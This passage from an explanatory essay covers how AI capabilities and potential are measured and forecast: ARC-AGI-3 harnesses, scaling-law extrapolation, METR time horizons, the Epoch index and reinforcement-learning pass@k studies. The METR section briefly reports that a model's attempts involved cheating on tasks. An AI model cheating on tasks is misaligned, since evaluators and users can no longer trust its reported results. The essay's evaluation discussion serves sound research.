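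Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3, and never completes level 4. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%. Even if it had been much more efficient than people on those three levels, its score could not have exceeded 40%, because they account for only 6 of the 15 points. The final result is the average score over all games.

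Before the launch, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equated action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are related, but the action count includes both the actions an agent uses to discover the rules and those it uses to carry out its plan. If two agents worked out the rules of a maze game equally fast, the one that found the shorter route would get the higher score.

The count also excludes thinking. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score penalises unnecessary exploration quadratically but does not penalise internal computation. An agent can consider a thousand possible rules between two key presses without lowering its score. This fits Chollet's definition, which concerns experience. But a company paying for the computation might prefer an agent that presses a few more keys and thinks less, so the foundation reports the cost of each run alongside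 the score.

### From 0.5% to 100%

At the launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the foundation's official leaderboard with 0.50%. By 24 July, Anthropic's new model had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse, scoring 7.8%, and OpenAI suspected that the test conditions were responsible. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the results when OpenAI ran the games with its own software. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn, and the other let it compress a long history when space ran out (compaction). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings.

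The foundation now reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for OpenAI's next flagship model, released in September, at six settings for how much it reasons. The gap is in percentage points, and the rounded costs are in thousands of US dollars.

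| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

Astra's best scores with the two harnesses are 37 points apart. The harness also mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also corrected its earlier comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. With both models in that harness, the improvement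 was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Since then, other models have reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. These figures can be treated as progress over Astra's 62.7% only if the harnesses match, since the harness alone can make a difference of that size.

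### Which harness measures learning?

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the gap can't come from anything it had learned before the test. Most of the gap probably comes from memory. A player who learns in turn 10 that a red block opens a door, but forgets it by turn 15, must discover it again or play without knowing it. Under the Standard harness, Astra could avoid this only by deciding in advance what to write down.

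ARC Prize considers both harnesses informative. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and ARC Prize believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The same disagreement about scaffolds arises when evaluators try to draw out the most a system can do.

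Chollet judges fairness by whether someone made the software for the benchmark. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games but accepts general settings available to every customer. He concedes that comparisons are less equal when companies use different settings, but accepts this if they report the settings and costs clearly.

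Good evidence supports his rule. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using a few of the public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, while in another game it scored 0.0% either way. Much of the understanding in the successful case must have come from the researchers. Retained reasoning is different because it contains only what the model worked out itself.

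The Provider Adapter score therefore seems the better measure of how efficiently Astra learns in the form customers can use. Nobody would test how efficiently a child learns by making her forget most of her thoughts after every move. But the score describes Astra together with its memory system, so an evaluator should not use it to predict how Astra would learn in software without one.

### Learning in the test or preparation before it

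A high score could mean that a model learned the games during the test, or that its developer had prepared it so well for such games that it had little left to learn. The rapid rise in scores fits either explanation. Companies had known the format since the foundation released a preview in July 2025, so they had more than a year to train models on similar games before Astra appeared.

Direct memorisation is unlikely, because the official scores come from games that the foundation keeps private and that differ considerably from the public ones. There is some risk of a leak, since an evaluator has to send the games to a company's servers to test its model. The foundation keeps another 55 games under tighter control for its own competition.

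Astra's notes also suggest that it learned during play. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its planned steps. When ARC Prize tested it with a harness that let it run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added rules for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. A model that already knew the game would have had no reason to build its solution in stages.

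The gap between the harnesses also suggests that Astra depended heavily on what it had worked out while playing. It lost 37 points without its reasoning from earlier turns, and that loss should have been fairly small if it had already known the games completely. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that knew all the rules could still lose track of a long plan.

But Astra presumably acquired its skill at making such notes in training. In Chollet's terms, this skill is part of P, which the score leaves out. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. By the foundation's measure, it learned more efficiently than people do. By Chollet's formula, that conclusion also requires Astra to have no more relevant prior knowledge than a person, and nobody has measured how much either has.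 The people also had prior knowledge, from a lifetime of handling objects and, in many cases, years of playing computer games.

An evaluator could look for preparation by comparing the number of actions an agent takes with the fewest needed by someone who already knows the rules. The foundation estimates this minimum for its games. On a first attempt, even an excellent learner must use some actions to find out how a game works. If an agent regularly came close to the minimum in games whose rules it could not guess from the picture, it probably knew something about them beforehand.

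Preparation matters less if it helps with every new task than if it only helps with games on coloured grids, where it matters a great deal. On this view, a developer who trains a model on thousands of games and makes it quicker at learning anything has increased its potential, just as a good school might teach a child how to study. In ARC Prize's results, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, although the two tests supposedly measure similar abilities. Perhaps its training covered the puzzles better than the games, or perhaps exploration is a separate and harder skill.

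### Efficient learning and later abilities

A model's weights do not change as it learns a game in ARC-AGI-3, so once the software deletes the model's notes and reasoning, the model would have to learn the game again. The benchmark measures how efficiently a model acquires a temporary skill, whereas a company that wants a model to learn Latin would want it to retain the language.

Some benchmarks measure learning over longer periods. LifelongAgentBench, which Junhao Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives agents a series of related tasks with databases, operating systems and collections of linked facts, so that skills from one task can help with later ones. Simply showing an agent its past successes had limited benefit, because many were irrelevant and they took up space in the prompt. An agent can therefore learn well within a task and still benefit little from its experience of earlier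 ones.

ARC-AGI-3 also has a ceiling, because a model can score no more than 100% on a game. Several models now score above 97%, so the scores can hardly show which of them learns best. The number of actions each model took would still separate them to some extent. But ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people. If that pattern is general, differences in score mostly reflect how many games a model understood and, to a lesser extent, how quickly it learned them.

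The foundation describes the benchmark as narrow, with predictable rules and fixed goals, and does not claim that Astra's results amount to general intelligence. Before using such scores to measure potential at Latin, an evaluator would have to check whether the models that learned the games with fewer actions also needed fewer exercises to reach 80%.

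## The view that evaluators should project a line of systems forward

Suppose a company has trained four versions of a language model, each with more computation than the last, and plans to train a fifth. People who take this view use the first four as evidence of what the fifth will be able to do, and it makes no difference to them whether the fourth changes after its release.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define potential in terms of a single machine that acquires an ability. When a company replaces one model with a better one, no machine acquires an ability, although the company has learned to build better models. The projected 95% in Latin can therefore be correct even if no amount of training would bring the present model to that score, and a user who downloads the present model does not get its successor.

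### When the successor is the right subject

Projecting a line of systems forward makes sense when a decision will outlast the current model. A regulator that takes two years to write a rule will apply it to models that don't exist yet, and a company may need a year to build the security that a more dangerous model would require. Retesting models whenever they change doesn't help either of them, because the future models can't be tested yet. But it would be strange to block the release of a harmless model because its successor may be dangerous.

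The successor also has to come from much the same methods. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds to capability across changes in size, architecture and training settings, as long as the training data stay the same. A company that changes the data between versions can no longer rely on that correspondence.

### From computation to a task score

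To make a projection, engineers train several small models with different amounts of computation and record the loss of each. The results usually lie close to a smooth curve. For example, each tenfold increase in computation might remove 20% of the part of the loss that training can reduce. If that part is 1.00 for the smallest model, it will be 0.80 for a model trained with ten times as much computation and 0.64 for one trained with a hundred times as much, so the engineers can expect about 0.51 with a thousand times as much.

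They then relate the loss to performance on a task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a typical formula:

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

Here y is the task score and x measures how badly the model predicts text it did not see in training. The engineers choose a, b and c to fit the models they already have, then insert the x they expect for the next model.

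Others skip the loss and fit the score directly to computation, or to a general capability score that summarises many tests. With any of these methods, the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. The Latin model scored 30% without examples, and in the earlier calculation of compute-equivalent gain, a model trained with five times the computation would score 55%. A straight line that adds 25 points for every fivefold increase reaches 95% at about 66 times the original computation. An S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches 100% can pass through the same two points, but reaches 95% only at about 340 times. The company would need results from more models to choose between the two curves.

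### A steady gain that looks sudden

Scores are especially hard to extrapolate on tasks that require many correct steps in a row. Suppose translating a Latin passage takes 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the result. If a model has the same chance s of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of translating the passage correctly is s²⁰. Raising s from 0.90 to 0.99 raises that chance from about 12% to about 82%.

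The table shows an invented line of six models, each of which makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

| Model | Success on each step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 90% | 12% |
| 4 | 95% | 36% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 6 | 98.75% | 78% |

An evaluator who gave the first two models 100 passages each and counted complete translations would probably find none from the first and one or two from the second. The evaluator would have no reason from those results to expect the sixth model to complete 78. An evaluator who marked every step could see the mistakes halve from one model to the next and predict the whole table.

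The jump still matters to a publisher, who can sell complete translations but not passages with 18 correct steps out of 20. The sensible procedure is to extrapolate the score for each step, then convert it into the score the publisher cares about. This conversion is less accurate for real tasks, because a model may notice and correct a mistake, or an early mistake may cause others.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

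In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they were right, projection would fail for the abilities that evaluators most want to foresee.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that emergence was a "mirage" that appeared only when researchers used nonlinear or discontinuous measures, such as counting complete 20-step translations. But *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the measure doesn't remove that requirement. This shows that some jumps are real,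 but not how many of the abilities people care about have such a threshold.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, found that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but leave others. For instance, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, each resulting model may either have the ability or lack it, even though the average rises gradually with size. This is a problem for a company that can afford to train only one large model, because a forecast of 50% might mean an even chance of success or failure. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also treats some jumps as artefacts of the measure and others as real breaks that occur at a particular loss.

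### Predictions from other models

Training a series of models just to fit a curve is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) used about 100 public models instead. Companies differ in how efficiently they turn computation into ability, so models from different families do not lie on one curve of score against computation. But Ruan found that a few underlying capability scores account for most of the differences in benchmark results. An evaluator can estimate these scores from standard tests, relate them to computation within each family, and relate them to the task of interest.

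With this method, several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves that Ruan could predict from smaller models. Ruan could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests, and how much future models would benefit from chain-of-thought prompting. However, developers often prepare their models for well-known tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such preparation can make performance look more predictable than it is, and can mix the effect of computation with that of a later release date. It estimates the upper boundary of what models reach after further training, given the computation used to train them. This is probably more useful than an average to someone worried about danger.

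In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied a harder case, in which every existing model does no better than guessing. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. By fine-tuning small models on different amounts of data, they can measure how much the model size needed for the ability changes, and estimate what size would be needed without fine-tuning.

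The researchers tested the method on general knowledge, maths word problems, common-sense questions and judgements of grammar. Larger open models could already do all four, so the researchers could hide those results, predict them from the small models and check the predictions. In some cases they accurately predicted whether models with up to four times the computation would have the ability. That is a useful warning for a company about to make a modest increase, but a fourfold increase is much smaller than the 66-fold or 340-fold increase in the Latin example.

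### How often predictions hold

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that a curve fitted to smaller models accurately predicted the average performance, over many tasks, of two larger models with 1.4 billion and 6.7 billion weights. Predictions for individual tasks were much noisier, so the method would be less useful to an evaluator interested only in Latin than to one interested in the average.

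Lourie and colleagues re-examined the 46 tasks in this work one by one. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit. As models got better at predicting text, performance on the other 28 fell, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend. These were mostly established tests, not cases the researchers had picked for being strange.

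The results also depended on which text was used to measure loss. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed. Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different patterns on three of them. For one of the three, one study seemed to show no trend because it tested models that were too similar. So some of the failures may reflect weak data, and the researchers say better techniques could reduce them.

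Newer methods do not assume a particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns how accuracy tends to change from the records of open models. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, and it also worked on families of models absent from its training data. Because it uses a model's accuracy so far, it is better suited to models already in training than to those whose training has not begun. An average error of 2 points can also include a few large errors.

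### METR's time horizons

METR's projections use release dates rather than computation. They track a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model would complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records their times, though it relies on estimates for some tasks. It then gives the tasks to a model, fits an S-shaped curve of success against human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours.

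*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The seven-month trend soon proved too low as a forecast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025, so the trend implied about three hours a year later. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval was 5 to 66 hours, so even the lower bound was above the forecast.

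The estimated rate depends on which years the fit includes. METR (2026) published the three doubling times below in January 2026. The last column uses each one to project the horizon of the best model in early September 2026, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes at its release in November 2025.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Projection for September 2026 |
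|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 15 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 24 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 48 hours |

METR published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the projections from the two shorter periods were more accurate than the one from the full record since 2019. The full record contains more data, but much of it comes from models built by methods that companies have since changed. The comparison is only rough, because METR had changed its tasks and corrected a statistical mistake in the meantime.

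Changing the tasks can alter the trend even when the models stay the same. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for models as they take people longer. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed most of this easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 had one of about 40. The horizon then doubled about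 every three and a half months, reaching 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, even though each doubling should have been harder. If the 12-hour estimate is roughly right, progress after 2024 was more impressive than the horizons alone suggest.

### Why METR distrusts its highest values

In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs many tasks that the model can do and many that it can't. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, a few successes or failures can move the estimate by many hours.

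Scoring decisions can have an even larger effect. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An evaluator cannot settle which of these figures to project forward by choosing a different curve.

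Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic because they must be gradable by a program and none involves working with other agents. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard. METR also publishes a horizon for 80% success, which is much shorter but has grown at a similar rate. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, also at different levels. A test described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) lends some support to Witkin's objection. Models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful.

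### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This lets evaluators track models over several years, even as old tests become too easy and new ones replace them. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to reason this way improved by 6 points a year.

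GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 143 in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. By November, two newer models had taken the top places, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The index rises fairly steadily while methods stay the same, but a forecast can go badly wrong when the methods change. The best model of June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130. If we project its score forward at 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning, we get about 137 for August 2025. GPT-5 scored 13 points more than that, which is over two years of progress at the old rate. A forecaster in June 2024 with excellent data on every earlier model could still have missed this, because the data did not include the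 new kind of training.

To turn the index into a forecast about tasks, an evaluator has to relate it to a more concrete measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would grow about sevenfold each year.

Naam thinks such forecasts greatly overstate what models can do at work. Using the companies' own records, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons projected from the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Hong also found that neither of the top two models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch's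 own office.

But models are improving on real work too. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for running models. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If they handed over harder tasks, the rise in the completion rate understates the progress.

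### Forecasts of faster progress

Projection becomes harder if the models start to speed up their own line of development. In November 2026, METR estimated how much Anthropic's models were doing this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the models' scores on the company's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it. Naam cites two economists who found that increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

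This was more than some specialists had expected. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's plausible range for the overall speedup was about 1.3 to 3 times, which barely overlaps with his.

Other forecasters expected too much. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Another user called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. By Naam's account, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, so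 the curve was only a few months early at that point. But the scenario also had models completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months, when METR's figure was about a working week even at 50% success. Because the curve steepens, a delay of a few months soon becomes a very large error in predicted task length.

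## Whether training uncovers an ability or creates it

Training on several thousand exercises raised the Latin model's score from 30% to 80%. The 80% is evidence of what the original model could do only if the exercises uncovered grammar it had already learned from its original training text, rather than teaching it that grammar. An evaluator who judges present performance can test both versions without knowing which happened. One who wants the most that the original model can do has to know before reporting a figure. So does one who measures learning efficiency, since a system deserves little credit for quickly showing a skill it already had.

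Researchers have debated this mostly for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to reason. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so every rewarded solution is one the model produced itself.

### Pass@k

The usual evidence in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, so a model that nearly always fails in one attempt can look very capable in 256.

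An evaluator doesn't know the true success rate and has to estimate pass@k from a sample. If the model makes n attempts and c of them are correct, putting c/n into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. OpenAI researchers proposed an unbiased estimator in 2021:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts, chosen from the n, that contain no correct answer. Suppose the Latin model makes 10 attempts at a question and gets one right. There are 252 ways to choose five of the 10 attempts, and 126 of them leave out the correct one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The simple formula would have given 41%, using the observed success rate of 10%.

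### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion on six sets of maths problems, and other models on programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did much better when given one attempt per problem. With more attempts, the base models usually caught up and overtook them. On one maths set, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

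The table covers one training run of Qwen2.5-7B. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad problems, and the researchers kept 821 of them for testing. MATH500 is an easier set of 500 problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
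| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By the end of training, the model solved nearly three times as many Omni-MATH problems in one attempt as it had before, but about 43 fewer of the 821 problems when given 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. On their reading, much of the ability remains hidden even after training, since the trained model solves about 28% of the problems in one attempt, while the base model solves 69% in 256.

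They also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME24, 30 problems from an American school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the base model did not solve. The base model also gave high probability to solutions the trained model had written, although they checked only two problems.

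The narrowing is less general than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts on MATH500, and three matched or slightly beat it on Omni-MATH. The clear losses came later in training.

Pass@k can also show when training extends a model's ability. A model fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, clearly beat its base model no matter how many attempts each was given. This is teaching in the ordinary sense, because the solutions came from another model.

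### Lucky guesses

When a model gets many attempts at each problem (a high k), it is more likely to succeed by guessing. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number that Yue and colleagues allowed on AIME24. If the base models led at high k only because they guessed more widely, their lead would not be evidence of ability.

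Yue and colleagues checked this by reading each model's solutions to the problems it solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, with at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model had sound solutions to 23 of 25. For AIME24, they first removed the problems that a model could occasionally answer without any working, which left 18. The base model had sound solutions to five of the six hard problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six.

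It isn't always clear what counts as sound reasoning. One of the base model's solutions printed as correct is for a problem about the possessions of 900 townspeople. The model adds four numbers and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, giving the right answer, 73. The method was correct, so this was hardly a blind guess, but a strict examiner would take off marks for the arithmetic.

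The programming results are better evidence, because a program that passes a whole set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The base models caught up in programming too, so guessing probably inflates the AIME scores but doesn't explain the general pattern.

### Does longer training help?

By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in "ProRL" (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. "Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs" (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training that achieves this as longer and "carefully controlled". The control must matter a good deal, because the model in Yue and colleagues' run could solve fewer problems, given 256 attempts at each, the longer it was trained.

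In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary training might have this effect even if it also creates new abilities. Raising a model's success rate on a problem from 0 to 1% adds 92 points to pass@256 for that problem, while raising it from 12.5% to 100% adds almost nothing. Usually, the model makes eight attempts at each problem during training, so a problem with even one success has an observed rate of at least 12.5%. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, and the model may then lose rare solutions to other problems.

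Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average score on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Chance could explain some of these changes, since a model with a true success rate of 0.5% on a problem has about a 28% chance of failing it 256 times in a row.

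Chen and colleagues' other experiment is harder to explain by chance alone. They trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. The training penalised wrong solutions without supplying correct ones. If the improvement is real, the model found correct solutions partly by learning to avoid wrong ones.

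The finished method, which concentrates on such problems, improved only slightly on the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, it scored 96.6% on MATH-500, compared with 96.2% for the base model. It scored 81.1% compared with 80.9% on another set, and tied on a third. Its 10-point lead on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30. The experiments used one set of training problems and models of about 7 billion weights, so the evidence that reinforcement learning extends a model's range is weaker than the evidence that it need not narrow it.

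Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives a related explanation for the losses. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. Under GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that compares the attempts, eight failures give no direct signal about that problem. Training on other problems still changes the shared weights, so the model may lose the rare correct solution before producing it often enough to be rewarded.

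Zhou's method is almost the opposite of Chen and colleagues'. When the base model fails a problem eight times out of eight, Zhou stops training for success on it and keeps the model's answers close to the base model's, whereas Chen and colleagues concentrate their training on such problems. Yet both report better results at high k than ordinary training. One method may work by removing the updates that cause the narrowing, and the other by protecting the problems it affects. Either way, much of the narrowing is avoidable, so it is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can create.

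### A little outside help

Cai and colleagues obtained a much larger improvement. They had a model attempt each problem 256 times to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems and continued with ordinary reinforcement learning, repeating the procedure three times. Across five models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

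Because the models also learned from the teacher's solutions, this is poor evidence that reinforcement learning alone can create abilities. But the teaching covered only 60 problems, and the models improved on others too. Perhaps the solutions taught them a few widely useful habits, such as checking their work. Or perhaps the models could already do more than 256 attempts revealed, in which case Yue and colleagues are wrong to treat pass@256 as the upper limit on existing ability.

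*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* suggests how a new ability could come from old ones. In the earlier example of a 20-step translation, raising the success rate on each step from 60% to 90% increased the rate of complete translations from almost zero to about 12%. If training on shorter passages did this, pass@256 would rise from below 1% to near certainty, although the model could already do every step. Whether training created an ability here depends on whether the evaluator means the ability to do the steps or the whole translation.

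*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved but reports a consensus that the answer depends on the problem. Reinforcement learning makes success more frequent on problems the base model can already solve, and it may produce new abilities on problems near the edge of the model's competence.

### Limits that more computation can't move

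Both sides want to find a limit of the base model that no number of attempts can overcome. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) gives a formal account of such limits, separating what a deployed system could do with its information and tools from what it can do with a given amount of computation. Thinking longer or trying more often can only help the system do more of what was already possible, while new evidence, tools or memory can expand what is possible.

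In Latin, for example, *mensa* with a short final vowel means "table" as the subject of a sentence, while with a long vowel it is the ablative. Most printed texts don't mark the difference. If a test shows a model only the word *mensa*, and the two cases are equally common, no amount of reasoning will let it identify the case more than 50% of the time. Showing it the rest of the sentence removes that limit.

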